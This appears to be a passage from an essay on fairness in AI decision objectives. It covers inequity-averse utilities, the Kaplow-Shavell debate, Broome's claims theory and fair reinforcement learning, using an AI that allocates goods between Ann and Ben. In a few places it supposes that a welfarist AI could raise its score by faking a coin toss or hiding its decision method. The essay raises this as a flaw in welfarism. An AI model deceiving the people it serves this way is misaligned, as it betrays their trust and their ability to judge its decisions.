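Saito describes a better test. The AI could offer Ann a coin toss that leaves Ben either 1 unit ahead of her or 1 unit behind, with her own payoff fixed at 0. It could then find the equal loss for both of them that she considers just as bad as the toss. With her α and β, that loss is 0.4 if δ is 0, 0.2 if δ is 0.5, and 0 if δ is 1.

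### The conflict with expected utility

Saito's formula violates the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you like outcome A at least as much as outcome B, you should also like a coin toss that gives A on tails at least as much as one that gives B on tails, as long as both give the same result on heads. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that even a weak concern for fair chances conflicts with the axiom.

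In their example, someone would rather have 8 while another person gets 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a coin flip decides the payoffs, and heads gives the first person 1,000 and the other nothing. The first person may then prefer that tails give them 7 each, to make up for the other's poor prospects under heads. That switch is reasonable, but the axiom forbids it. The Fehr-Schmidt, Bolton-Ockenfels and Charness-Rabin models therefore all leave out fair chances if we extend them to gambles by taking expected utility.

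Fudenberg and Levine's other result concerns fairness in results. They prove that no transitive preferences can have all three of these features:

- For at least one toss, the person prefers that both people do well or badly together.
- The person's ranking of gambles over their own payoff does not depend on which side of the coin brings the other person's good result.
- Swapping heads and tails makes no difference.

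The last feature is hard to give up, so someone who cares about unequal results cannot evaluate risks to their own payoff separately from what happens to others. An AI could not simply learn Ben's attitude to risk from gambles he takes alone and then add his concern for fairness.

These results weaken the case for adding up complete utilities. The usual argument for using a sum is Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that every individual obeys expected utility theory. Ann and Ben violate this assumption if they have any inequity aversion and a δ above 0, so a designer who counts their concern for fair chances can't rely on the theorem.

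Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, find an exception. They split a person's utility from a gamble into what she would get if she were alone and the change caused by another person's presence. In their example, Alice has two options, with expected payoffs to her of 5 and 15, while Bob's is 10 either way. The inequality between their prospects lowers her utility by 1 under each option, to 4 and 14. Mixing the options equally gives each of them an expected payoff of 10, so that loss disappears. Expected utility theory requires the mixture to be worth the average of 4 and 14, which is 9. This is possible only if Alice dislikes mixing for its own sake by exactly 1 unit, so that even alone she would value the mixture's expected payoff of 10 at 9.

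The exception does not give an AI a reason to toss a coin. Alice's gain from equal prospects and her dislike of mixing cancel out, so her total utility gives the mixture no advantage. Ismail and Peeters also prove that if Alice obeys expected utility theory both alone and with Bob, she cannot be averse to inequality in expected payoffs.

### Describing the loss differently

A designer can instead keep expected utility and describe the outcomes in more detail. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from being passed over, and Ben can mind it less. Suppose that for both Ben and Ann, α is 0.5 for being passed over but 0.2 for losing a fair draw. A toss now scores 7 − 2 = 5, compared with 2 for giving the item to either of them outright. The AI also has a reason to accept the result. If Ann wins and the AI tosses again, she will feel passed over if she loses the second toss, and the sum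 will be 2. Tossing again therefore has an expected score of 3.5, compared with 5 for giving her the item.

Sally Blount's experiment gives this approach some support, since people accepted smaller shares from a random device than from a person who stood to gain.

The objection to adding people's chances to the outcomes is that it makes the theory empty. If the description of an outcome can include anything about how it came about, no choice can violate State Dominance. An AI that gave Ann every item on Mondays could claim that "losing on a Monday" was a different outcome for Ben. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that adding chances satisfies the axiom "at least formally", and leave open whether to do so or abandon the axiom.

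An advocate of the proposal can partly answer this by saying that the new description matters only if it changes somebody's utility, and Ben does not care what day it is. This makes the theory testable, but the value of a fair draw then depends on what Ben minds and, if utility is felt experience, on what he believes. Suppose the item is worth 11 to Ann and 10 to Ben. A real coin toss has an expected score of 5.25, but if the AI only pretends to toss a coin and gives Ann the item, the score is 5.5.

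The richer descriptions are also hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's theorem, which requires people to rank every gamble over the outcomes. One of those gambles would make Ben certain to lose a fair draw, but a fair draw must give him a chance of winning.

### Being heard and treated impartially

People also care about procedures that involve no chance. Someone in a dispute may value putting their case to an impartial judge even if they lose. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, call such concerns law-related preferences and argue that a legal policy based on satisfying preferences has to count them. If a hearing raises Ben's utility by 1 unit and the burden of holding it is 0.4 units, a welfarist AI should hold it even when the hearing cannot change the decision.

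The strength of these preferences is disputed. Hoffman and O'Shea discuss whether laboratory results on procedural justice carry over to real life, whether the methods are sound and whether the preferences are relevant to welfare. They concede that such preferences are hard to measure in market terms, but consider the evidence too strong for economists to ignore.

Results from experiments on fair chances are also mixed. In one that Saito cites, 60 people could take one euro, give it to the Red Cross or leave the decision to a 50-50 chance, and 25 percent left it to chance. But people with money at stake may value fair chances more than their choices suggest. Trautmann and Wakker find clear evidence that people care about the process when they judge it before the result is known. Afterward, concern for outcomes is more common, though some people still care about the process. An AI could therefore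 get quite different estimates of how much the same people value a fair process, depending on whether it asks before or after the result.

Some research reviewed by Hoffman and O'Shea suggests that people sometimes do not want economic reasoning to settle legal questions. This preference creates an odd problem for a welfarist AI. Suppose Ann and Ben would each lose 2 units if they knew the AI had decided between them by adding up their utilities. The AI could raise the sum by using another method, or by hiding the one it used. Hoffman and O'Shea report that Kaplow and Shavell considered something similar for judges, who might need to present economically motivated decisions in a "language of fairness". The psychologist Jonathan Baron instead proposed teaching utilitarian principles in schools, which would change the preference rather than satisfy it.

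### Kornhauser's objection

Even complete and accurate preferences about procedures leave open when to evaluate the result. In *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, Kornhauser (2003) raises two objections to incorporation. The first is that putting people's concerns about rights into their preferences does not resolve the tension between *ex ante* and *ex post* evaluation of institutions.

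Suppose ten people have 10 units each. A project would give nine of them 12 and leave one, chosen by a fair draw, with nothing. Everyone's expected payoff rises to 10.8, so if all ten judge gambles by expected payoffs, they all want the project. After the draw, counting aversion to inequity, the unlucky person has a utility of −6 and the others have 11.6 each. The total is 98.4, down from 100 at the start. An AI that goes by how people value the gamble before the draw would approve the project, but one that adds up their utilities after the draw would reject it against everyone's wishes.

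Now suppose each of them also believes that people have a right to a fair draw, and would lose 3 units if the draw were rigged. This gives the AI a reason to hold the draw honestly. But the draw in the example is already fair, so neither total changes and the conflict remains. The ten people could vote on which evaluation to use, but the AI would then be following a decision procedure that does not come from summing their utilities.

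### What the AI would have to record

To register fair chances, an objective over individual outcomes needs more than each person's final payoff, or even the pleasure and pain that go with it. It would have to record at least the following for Ann and Ben:

- **The chance each of them had at the start.** Without this, the AI cannot tell a lost draw from a decision to pass Ben over, and may keep tossing.
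- **Whether the chance was real.** Bradley and Stefánsson mean an objective probability rather than anyone's belief. If the AI can predict its own random number generator and choose when to draw, Ben may have had no chance at all.
- **Whether the AI kept to the result.** This covers both a second toss and giving the item to Cara.
- **Whether their claims were equal.** If Ann needs the item much more, an even chance may be unfair to her. Deciding this takes a theory of what people are owed, such as John Broome's account of claims.
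- **How the AI reached its decision.** This includes whether it heard both of them and whether it would have treated them the same way if they had swapped places.

The designer also has to decide how much these facts matter. In Saito's formula, a coin toss scores 10 · δ · (α + β) more than giving the item to Ann. If neither person minds inequity, that advantage is zero, and the AI can give Ann every item.

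## Whether wanting fairness is the same as fairness mattering

Kaplow and Shavell would see nothing wrong with giving Ann every item if nobody minded. They treat how much fairness counts as an empirical question about people's tastes, and argue that giving it any further weight makes people worse off for no good reason. Their critics reply that people who object to unfairness are making a claim that could be true or false, and that adding up their objections does not show whether it is true.

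### The case for counting only the taste

Kaplow and Shavell include a taste for fairness in well-being because they think an analyst should not decide which of the things people value contribute to it. *The Taste for Fairness* (2002), Ward Farnsworth's critique of their book, takes its title from this concession. The concession can be large, since people's aversion to inequity is often enough to make the AI choose option B.

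Kaplow and Shavell reject principles that give weight to anything besides well-being, such as who caused an injury or who made a promise. They do not object to a welfare function that favours the worse off, as long as it depends only on how well off people are.

Their main argument is that giving any principle weight independent of welfare will sometimes make everyone worse off. The simplest proof uses a case in which everyone's situation is identical. Suppose every driver is as likely as any other to cause an accident, and as likely as any other to suffer one. Each is considering an extra trip that is worth 3 units to the driver but creates an expected harm of 5 units to someone else, even with careful driving.

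- Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay nothing, so everyone takes the trip. Each person gains 3 and expects to lose 5 from somebody else's trip, for a net loss of 2.
- Under strict liability, drivers pay for any harm they cause. The trip would cost each driver 5, so nobody takes it, and everyone is 2 units better off than under negligence.

A principle of corrective justice may hold that wrongdoers, and only wrongdoers, should pay for injuries. Careful drivers have done nothing wrong, so the principle favours a negligence rule, even though every driver would do better under strict liability. This doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because when everyone's situation is the same, a rule that lowers total well-being lowers it for each person.

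Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, also sketch a proof for people whose situations differ. Suppose an AI will give Ann and Ben 5 units of welfare each whether or not it hears their views first, and neither cares about being heard. A designer who believes in a right to a hearing adds 2 to the score of any decision that follows one, so the decision scores 12 with hearings and 10 without. If skipping the hearings saves effort and gives Ann and Ben an extra 0.5 each, the score without hearings rises only to 11. The AI therefore still holds the hearings, which leaves both people worse off. A smaller bonus would not remove the problem, because the saving could be smaller too.

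Kaplow and Shavell concede that real policies almost never make everyone better off. They think the symmetric case matters because it tests for impartiality. An unusually strong person might endorse "might makes right", but not if they had to imagine being the weaker party just as often. They also ask to whom a rule is fair if it leaves every person worse off.

Counting tastes for fairness makes such conflicts less likely. If Ben would give up more than 0.5 units to be heard, skipping the hearings no longer benefits everyone. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that the conflict disappears if even one person always prefers the outcome that the fairness principle selects. But Kaplow and Shavell's proof covers every possible set of preferences, including sets in which no one has that preference.

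### Letting fairness yield to unanimity

The legal scholars Howard Chang and Richard Craswell proposed hybrid theories that follow a principle of fairness unless everyone would be better off without it. In the example with hearings, an AI following such a theory would skip them and give Ann and Ben the extra 0.5.

Kaplow and Shavell object that such theories can rank options in a circle. Suppose the AI has three options, more hearings are fairer, and Ann and Ben care only about their payoffs.

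| Whom the AI hears | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ann | 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 |

On grounds of fairness, the AI ranks hearing both above hearing only Ann, and hearing only Ann above hearing neither. In each of those comparisons one person gains and the other loses, so unanimity doesn't settle either one. But Ann and Ben are both better off if the AI hears neither than if it hears both, so it ranks hearing neither above hearing both, which leaves every option with another ranked above it.

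Chang avoids the circularity by treating fairness as a right that people can waive together. Everyone is entitled to the fairest available option, and the AI departs from that option only for one that everyone prefers. With all three options available, Ann and Ben are entitled to have the AI hear both of them, and they waive this right to get 6 each. If hearing both becomes impossible, the fairest remaining option is to hear only Ann. She gets 9 from it and has no reason to waive her right to it, so Ben gets 3.

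The AI's choice between hearing only Ann and hearing neither therefore depends on whether it could have heard both, an option it would not have chosen anyway. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that it follows from taking waivable rights seriously, because the available options determine what people are entitled to and can trade away. The reply is consistent, but Ben's payoff still falls from 6 to 3 because a fairer option is no longer available.

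Kaplow and Shavell illustrate the point with the example of a rich man named Bill. A reform would save everyone else from near starvation, but it would violate a trivial right of Bill's and cost him a cent, and under the hybrid theory he can block it. Chang replies that the problem is the theory of fairness they assume, because a reasonable one would consider the starvation.

The other objection is that hybrid theories change their verdict abruptly. If a reform makes everyone better off, its unfairness counts for nothing, even when one person gains only a penny. But if that person loses a penny instead, the unfairness can decide the matter. Chang argues that the two cases differ in kind, because only the second reform makes someone worse off so that others can gain, and adds that two pennies can also reverse a utilitarian ranking. That is true, but only when the options are almost equally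 good, whereas in a hybrid theory two pennies can decide whether a serious injustice matters at all.

Craswell later sent Kaplow and Shavell a more precise version of his theory. By their account, it could require two policy changes in a row but forbid going directly to the final result.

### What the Pareto argument proves

The legal philosopher Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, argues that the conflict between fairness and well-being follows from definitions. Kaplow and Shavell define fairness as giving weight to something other than well-being, so pursuing it must sometimes reduce well-being, and they admit that this general claim is a tautology. Coleman points out that pursuing only well-being must likewise sometimes reduce fairness. Punishing an innocent person to keep the peace is a familiar example of how large that loss can be. Choosing well-being over fairness therefore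 requires a reason to think well-being matters more, and Coleman finds none in Kaplow and Shavell's book. Taggart (2016), in *The Limits of Kaplow and Shavell's Pareto Argument*, also concludes that the argument gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

The reversal is not quite symmetrical. Nobody gains from following a principle that makes everyone worse off, while punishing the innocent at least benefits somebody. This difference is a reason to set fairness aside when everyone would gain from doing so, but a poor reason to ignore it when Ann gains and Ben loses, as in the choice between options A and B.

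Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why fairness appeals to people, themselves included. Norms such as keeping promises and holding wrongdoers to account make everyday life go better, so people absorb them and then apply them to public policy, where these norms can do harm. Coleman replies that explaining a belief does not refute it. A surgeon who has lost a malpractice case may favour a cap on damages for selfish reasons, but the cap may still be a good idea. If usefulness explains why people believe in fairness, it can also explain why they believe in promoting welfare.

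Coleman thinks welfare matters because people can plan and live lives of their own. To do that, they need protection from those who disregard their interests and enough resources to carry out their plans. On this view, the reason to promote Ben's welfare is also a reason to treat him fairly. This is only a sketch, and a welfarist could reply that security and resources are valuable because they make people better off.

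Kaplow and Shavell's view also leaves open which social welfare function to use. The legal scholar Farber (2003), in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?*, observes that a welfarist cannot choose this function by its effect on social welfare, because that effect is undefined until the function is chosen. Farber concludes that the choice requires norms of fairness that do not come from welfarism. Even an AI that counts only utilities would then depend on its designer's judgement about fairness.

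### Tastes and judgements

Kornhauser's second objection to incorporation is that it treats moral judgements as if they were tastes. A preference for chocolate over vanilla cannot be mistaken, unlike a belief that vanilla is healthier or that buying chocolate is morally better because of how growers treat their workers. Ben makes a judgement of this kind when he says that option A is unfair. Adding it to the score as a loss of 8.5 units records how strongly he holds it, but not whether he is right.

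Kaplow and Shavell reply that they never treated all preferences alike. Like Harsanyi, they would let a planner correct preferences for false beliefs and too little deliberation. Their example is a crowd that wants to lynch a suspect soon after a terrible crime. The same people may deeply regret the lynching once they calm down, so the planner should not simply accept their first reaction.

Suppose each of 200 people would gain 1 unit of welfare from the lynching and the suspect would lose 150. Total welfare would rise by 50. If each of the 200 would also later suffer 2 units of regret, total welfare would fall by 350, so the AI would protect the suspect. This correction doesn't require a standard of fairness, because it uses only the crowd's later feelings.

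It also depends on those feelings. If the crowd would never regret the lynching, the sum again rises by 50. The AI could still object that the suspect may be innocent, or that lynchings spread fear and weaken the courts. But a larger crowd could outweigh those harms. Chang observes the same about a persecuted minority, whose losses will be outweighed if there are enough persecutors, however little each one gains. If the suspect is guilty and the crowd is calm and well informed, the remaining reason to call its preference mistaken is that even a guilty person deserves a trial, which is a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the crowd's preferences.

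Kaplow and Shavell would not use such a standard. They argue that someone who eats poison by mistake suffers even if they never find out, whereas someone who is mistaken about morality and never finds out feels no regret. They therefore count the tastes people actually have, not those they would have after more reflection. This excludes outside standards, but it is hard to reconcile with correcting preferences for insufficient deliberation, unless that deliberation is never about morality.

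If the thinking that corrects people's preferences can include thinking about morality, they may lose their taste for fairness. Kaplow and Shavell believe that principles of fairness have no sound rationale. If they are right, Ben might give up his objection to option A after thinking hard enough, and a planner who used his corrected preferences would no longer count it. *Some Sound and Fury from Kaplow and Shavell* similarly argues that they cannot consistently explain fairness as a stand-in for welfare and also allow for a taste for fairness.

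Kaplow and Shavell add that a person's view about fairness is part of their well-being only if it involves some underlying desire, such as a wish to avoid guilt. Otherwise it is an opinion on policy or ethics. This is a sensible limit on what counts as well-being, but it means that the utilities they use leave out some of people's moral convictions.

### Commitment and self-sacrifice

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) describes the convictions that this limit would exclude. A person who feels ill on hearing about torture, and tries to stop it, acts from what Sen calls sympathy. A person who is no worse off for hearing about it, but thinks it wrong and is prepared to act against it, acts from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they know will be worse for them.

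The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot represent such a choice. Suppose Ann would turn down option A so that she and Ben could have 4 each. If we infer her β from that choice, it must be above 0.6. With a β of 0.7, her utility is 3 in option A and 4 in option B, so under the formula she is better off giving up 6 units of payoff.

But perhaps only 0.1 of Ann's β of 0.7 is guilt she would feel, and the other 0.6 is commitment. If the AI counts only felt losses, and Ben has an α of 0, option A scores 9 and option B scores 8, so the AI gives Ann the 10 units even though she would have refused them on principle. If it counts all of her β, option A scores only 3 and the AI chooses option B, as she wishes, but it then treats her sense of duty as a harm to her.

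The philosopher Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, poses a dilemma for any theory that defines well-being in terms of preferences. The theory must either count everything a person cares about as part of their well-being or leave some concerns out.

If well-being includes everything a person cares about, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own well-being for a moral reason. Someone who would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than advance their career must be better off if the forest is saved. It also becomes hard to see why anyone would accept a collective decision that went against them. With Fehr and Schmidt's average parameters, Ann's utility is 6.85 in option A and 4 in option B. The 6.85 already includes her guilt, so she has no further moral concern that could lead her to accept B willingly.

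Counting every preference, including moral ones, also penalizes moral people. Suppose the AI gives Ann and Ben equal weight. All of Ann's weight goes to her own share, while Ben's is split equally between his own share and protecting a forest. A unit of payoff then adds twice as much to the AI's welfare score if it goes to Ann instead of Ben.

If the theory excludes moral concerns, Ann's sacrifice makes sense again, but the utilities no longer include fairness. Ann's and Ben's principled objections to the gap no longer count, and the AI returns to option A unless the gap still causes enough distress. Well-being would also omit much of what matters to people. Sobel asks why morality should be concerned only with what is left, when people might prefer that others promote the things they care about most.

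Sobel would let people decide for themselves which of their concerns carry their share of the weight. Under what he calls the autonomy principle, each person makes this choice well informed and knowing how it will be combined with everyone else's. Ben could put all of his weight on his own share, or keep half of it on the forest and accept that his own share will count for less. Ann could put hers on fairness without anyone having to pretend that fairness makes her better off.

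This describes Ann better than the Fehr-Schmidt formula does, and the designer does not have to sort moral preferences from personal ones. But it makes fairness optional. If Ann and Ben both put all their weight on their own payoffs, option A wins by 10 to 8. In a large group, people who want a fair outcome may also put their weight on their own payoffs and leave others to support fairness.

### Objecting to something because it is unfair

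If asked why he objects to option A, Ben might say that the AI could have given him 4, or that he worked as hard as Ann. He would not give his own objection as the reason. He objects because he thinks option A is unfair, so his objection cannot be what makes it unfair. Coleman distinguishes the claim that fairness is valuable because people have a taste for it from the claim that fairness is valuable and people therefore ought to want it.

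Kaplow and Shavell can avoid part of this objection. They claim that unfairness gives a planner no reason to act beyond its effects on people, not that Ben's displeasure makes option A unfair. But Ben rejects that claim too, because he thinks the AI should choose option B on account of how option A treats him. He would find it a poor answer if the AI offered to relieve his displeasure instead.

A subjectivist, who believes that moral standards depend on people's attitudes, can reply more directly that the word "because" can refer to two different explanations. People recoil from rotten meat because it smells disgusting, and the smell is disgusting because people are disposed to recoil from it. Similarly, Ben can object because he got less for the same work, while unequal pay for equal work counts as unfair because people are disposed to object to it. *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* defends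 the related view that our moral choices, if they are consistent, imply a set of preferences that describe exactly what we mean by goodness and justice.

The reply has to deal with cases like Jayamma's, in which the person treated unfairly has stopped objecting. A subjectivist can say that we judge her pay by our own present attitudes, and disapprove of it whether or not she does. This is a good answer to the charge that, under subjectivism, treatment stops being unfair whenever its victims are content. But it does not support the proposal, because the disapproval is ours, and the AI adds up the utilities of the people affected.

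Chang recounts an example of Sen's that shows the difference. A society has two members, one rich and one poor. In one outcome, the government taxes the rich person to help the poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person has the same utility in both outcomes. A welfarist must therefore rank the outcomes equally, even if the utilities include everything the two people care about.

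Most of us think the torture is worse, and a subjectivist can say that it is worse because we think so. But we are not members of that society, so the welfare sum does not include our attitude. Even if it did, our attitude would count as displeasure to be weighed against the torturer's pleasure, when we condemn giving that pleasure any weight. A subjectivist designer who shares this attitude has to build it into the AI's objective directly.

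## Other ways to put fairness into the objective

A designer who builds fairness into the objective has to decide what fairness is and how much it counts, but no longer has to find out how Ann and Ben feel about the gap. One option is to use a welfare function that favours whoever has less. Others are to count unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, to score or limit unfairness separately, and to have the AI follow principles that the people affected could accept.

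### Welfare functions that favour whoever has less

The smallest change is to leave people's feelings about inequity out and add up payoffs with a function that gives more weight to gains for people who have little. A common family is

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

where each u is what one person gets and γ sets the aversion to inequality. When γ is 0, W is the plain sum. As γ approaches 1, the AI ranks outcomes by the product of what people get. As γ grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

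| γ | Equal share as good as 8 and 2 | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | B |
| 1 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 3.2 | B |
| No limit | 2 | B |

The AI switches from A to B once γ passes about 0.24, even if neither Ann nor Ben dislikes the inequality. It also never gains by destroying what Ann has, because raising her payoff cannot lower the score. But if γ is 1 or more, the AI may have no reason to help her. When a treatment works only for Ann, Ben has 0 whether or not she gets it, so the product is 0 in both cases. The designer then needs another rule to break the tie.

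The generalized Gini function instead ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each rank a fixed weight, with larger weights for the worse off. With weights of two thirds and one third, option A scores 3.33 and option B scores 4. All the weights must be positive, whereas the richest person's weight can be negative in a sum of inequity-averse utilities.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this function to steer an agent already trained to maximize total reward. A second network estimates how each possible action would affect the welfare score, and the method makes actions with higher estimates more likely. The network needs as input what each party has received so far, because a unit for Ben counts for more if he has the least. In the experiments, welfare improved substantially and total reward stayed competitive,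 without retraining the original agent.

Siddique and colleagues apply the function to each person's expected return, which gives the AI a reason to toss a coin. Tossing a coin for a single item worth 10 scores 5, while giving the item to Ann scores 3.33. If the AI instead applies the function to each possible outcome and averages the scores, both options score 3.33.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) average over results and prove that a language model then can't do better by choosing its answers at random. In their model, a chatbot can ask users about their preferences, which takes the users effort, or guess, which tends to favour majority tastes. They tested it on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The best number of questions was four when γ was 0, nine when it was 5 and ten when it was 10. In their theoretical model, however, a very high γ can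 bring the best number back to zero. Each question burdens a user as much as a correct guess benefits them, so the unluckiest user, for whom every guess is wrong, ends up with nothing however many questions the chatbot asks.

Someone still has to choose γ or the Gini weights. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that equal weights are also a judgement about distribution, so a designer cannot avoid the choice by using a plain sum. People who disagree about whether Ann's share should be 5 or 8 will probably also disagree about γ.

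These functions are still welfarist, so they are only as good as the utilities they combine. Suppose the AI measures utility by contentment and can cheer Ben up until having nothing feels as good to him as having 4. Option A then scores higher than option B when γ is 0.5. The functions also treat Ben the same whether he lost a fair draw or Ann took his share.

### Unfairness as a harm to the person treated unfairly

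A designer can make that distinction by counting unfairness itself as a loss to Ben, whether or not he minds it. Broome calls unfairness "plainly an individual harm" (quoted in Tomlin 2012, *On Fairness and Claims*). In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

To turn this into a score, the designer needs a rate at which unfairness does harm. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims, and a person loses h units of well-being for each unit they fall short of their proportional share. In option A, Ben falls 5 units short of his proportional share of the 10 units, so the score is 10 − 5h. The AI chooses option B if h is above 0.4. If Ann's claim is instead four times as strong as Ben's because she produced 8 of the 10 units, shares of 8 and 2 are fair, and 5 each would be unfair to her.

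The theory can also explain why Ann should get a treatment that works only for her. Ben would not benefit from it, so he plausibly has no claim to it, and the gap in their payoffs is not unfair. But this depends on what people have claims to. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of scarce medical care for the young and the old. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, but if they have a claim to treatment when ill, age makes no difference. Similarly, if Ben has a claim to good health, treating only Ann may still be unfair to him.

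Fairness in this theory depends only on how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another. If one item cannot be divided and Ann and Ben have equal claims to it, the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither. Broome adds a separate requirement that claims should be satisfied, which can outweigh fairness and justify giving the item to one of them. A coin toss gives Ann and Ben equal chances but unequal outcomes, so it is less fair than withholding the item but fairer than simply giving it to Ann.

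When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with the case of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. If the first claim is about a thousand times stronger, the lottery would have a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the finger instead of the life. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not call for a lottery here, because neglecting the strong claim would be far more unfair than neglecting the weak one. When claims are nearly equal, a weighted lottery seems more reasonable than giving the good to whoever has the slightly stronger claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* extends Broome's theory to AI and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions.

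The theory does not fully explain where claims come from. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude, but Piller notes that needing an onion for dinner gives a person a claim on very few people, if any. Tomlin adds that a theory based on claims cannot guide the distribution of goods that nobody is owed. If the 10 units are a windfall that neither Ann nor Ben has a claim to, nothing about option A is unfair under the theory.

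The philosopher Larry Temkin treats inequality as the total of individual complaints, rather than starting from what people are owed. On his account, people who are worse off than others through no fault of their own have a complaint, even if they never voice it. Jayamma would therefore have a complaint about her pay even though she had stopped objecting to it.

The size of a person's complaint depends on what their payoff is compared with. *Complaints and inequality* (Cowell and Ebert, 2004) lists three comparisons that Temkin considers. The table applies them to payoffs of 8 for Ann, 4 for Cara and 0 for Ben.

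| Compared with | Ben's complaint | Cara's complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-off person | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Everyone who is better off | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| The average | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For comparisons with the best-off person, Cowell and Ebert derive the measure

T = (Σ wₖ · (x_max − xₖ)^ε)^(1/ε)

Here x_max is the highest payoff, xₖ is person k's payoff, wₖ is the weight on that person's complaint, and ε sets how much large complaints dominate. When ε is very high, only the poorest person's complaint matters. When ε is zero or negative, T falls to zero as Cara catches up with Ann, even if Ben still has nothing. Both settings are mathematically possible, so a designer has to decide which complaints matter most.

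An AI could subtract c units of welfare for each unit of complaint. Option A would then score 10 − 10c, and the AI would choose option B if c were above 0.2. If c were above 1, it would also withhold Ann's treatment, as it would if α + β were above 1. The designer can avoid this by setting c below 1, however envious Ben is. But the designer also has to decide when a person is worse off through their own fault, which egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats disagree about.

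Counting unfairness as a harm keeps the objective based on individuals' well-being and offers a reply to Kaplow and Shavell's Pareto argument. If well-being includes the harm, an AI that maximizes total well-being never makes everyone worse off. But Kaplow and Shavell would deny that Ben is worse off for a shortfall he does not mind, so the reply only works for someone who already thinks unfairness matters apart from people's tastes.

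### A separate score or limit for fairness

Fairness can also enter the objective as a property of the whole distribution, without being part of anyone's well-being. An early example in AI is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020. One learning agent set tax rates in a simulated economy, where other agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. In one version, the tax-setting agent's goal was to maximize

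total income × (1 − G · n/(n − 1))

where G is the Gini coefficient and n is the number of people. The second factor measures equality. It is 0 when one person has everything and 1 when everyone has the same.

This product equals the sum of inequity-averse utilities for a population in which α + β is 1, although the simulated workers had no aversion to inequality. With two people, the product is twice the smaller payoff, so it is 0 for option A and 8 for option B. Extra income that goes only to the richest person does not change it. If a treatment works only for Ann, the product is 0 whether or not she gets it.

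Later work lets the designer choose a fairness measure and combine it with other goals. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) model a taxi platform that sets prices and sends drivers to different areas. The objective combines the platform's reward with a fairness measure over the drivers' expected rewards, such as a generalized Gini function or the lowest expected reward. In tests based on New York City taxi records, their method balanced fairness and efficiency better than the methods they compared it with.

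Tu and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes much simpler if all the drivers are alike. The system can then maximize the platform's reward plus the average driver's reward, as long as it treats drivers interchangeably, for example by choosing at random who gets which job. For Ann and Ben, the AI could give all 10 units to one of them by a fair draw. Each would expect 5, which is more than the 4 they get in option B, although one of them would end up with nothing. If option A always favours Ann, option B scores higher on a measure based on the lowest expected payoff.

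Other goals can also outweigh a separate fairness score. Suppose the AI adds the platform's profit to the lower of Ann's and Ben's payoffs. If option A earns the platform 5 units and option B earns it nothing, the AI chooses option A because its total is 5 and option B's is 4.

A strict limit prevents that. If nobody may get less than 3 units, the AI has to choose option B however much the platform earns from A. But a limit applies no matter how much people lose because of it. If the gap may not exceed 5, the AI must give Ann and Ben 3 units each rather than 10 to Ann and 4 to Ben, even though both would be better off with the unequal split. A minimum of 3 units avoids this mistake, but no option meets it when only Ann can benefit from a treatment.

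Rosenfeld and Xu make the related criticism that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but cannot express how much benefit a system produces. A constraint that only requires equal shares is met whether everyone gets 1 unit or 4. The designer therefore still needs an objective for choosing among the options that the constraint allows.

### Principles that people could accept

The approaches so far all give the AI something to maximize, if only within limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop the goal of maximizing people's combined preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters and should not be the target. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

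This criticism applies directly to inequity-averse utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider models in which one person's utility depends on other people's, and regard them as only a partial solution. Such a model can record that Jayamma accepts lower pay, but it gives the AI no way to assess whether the norm behind her acceptance is oppressive.

One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected negotiate or would accept. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, while an assistant would help its user without harming others. Under such standards, a majority could not always override a minority. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over a model that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

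Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is also more realistic than asking companies to build a perfectly impartial planner, which would go against their commercial incentives. People with different interests can accept a limited set of rules without agreeing on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

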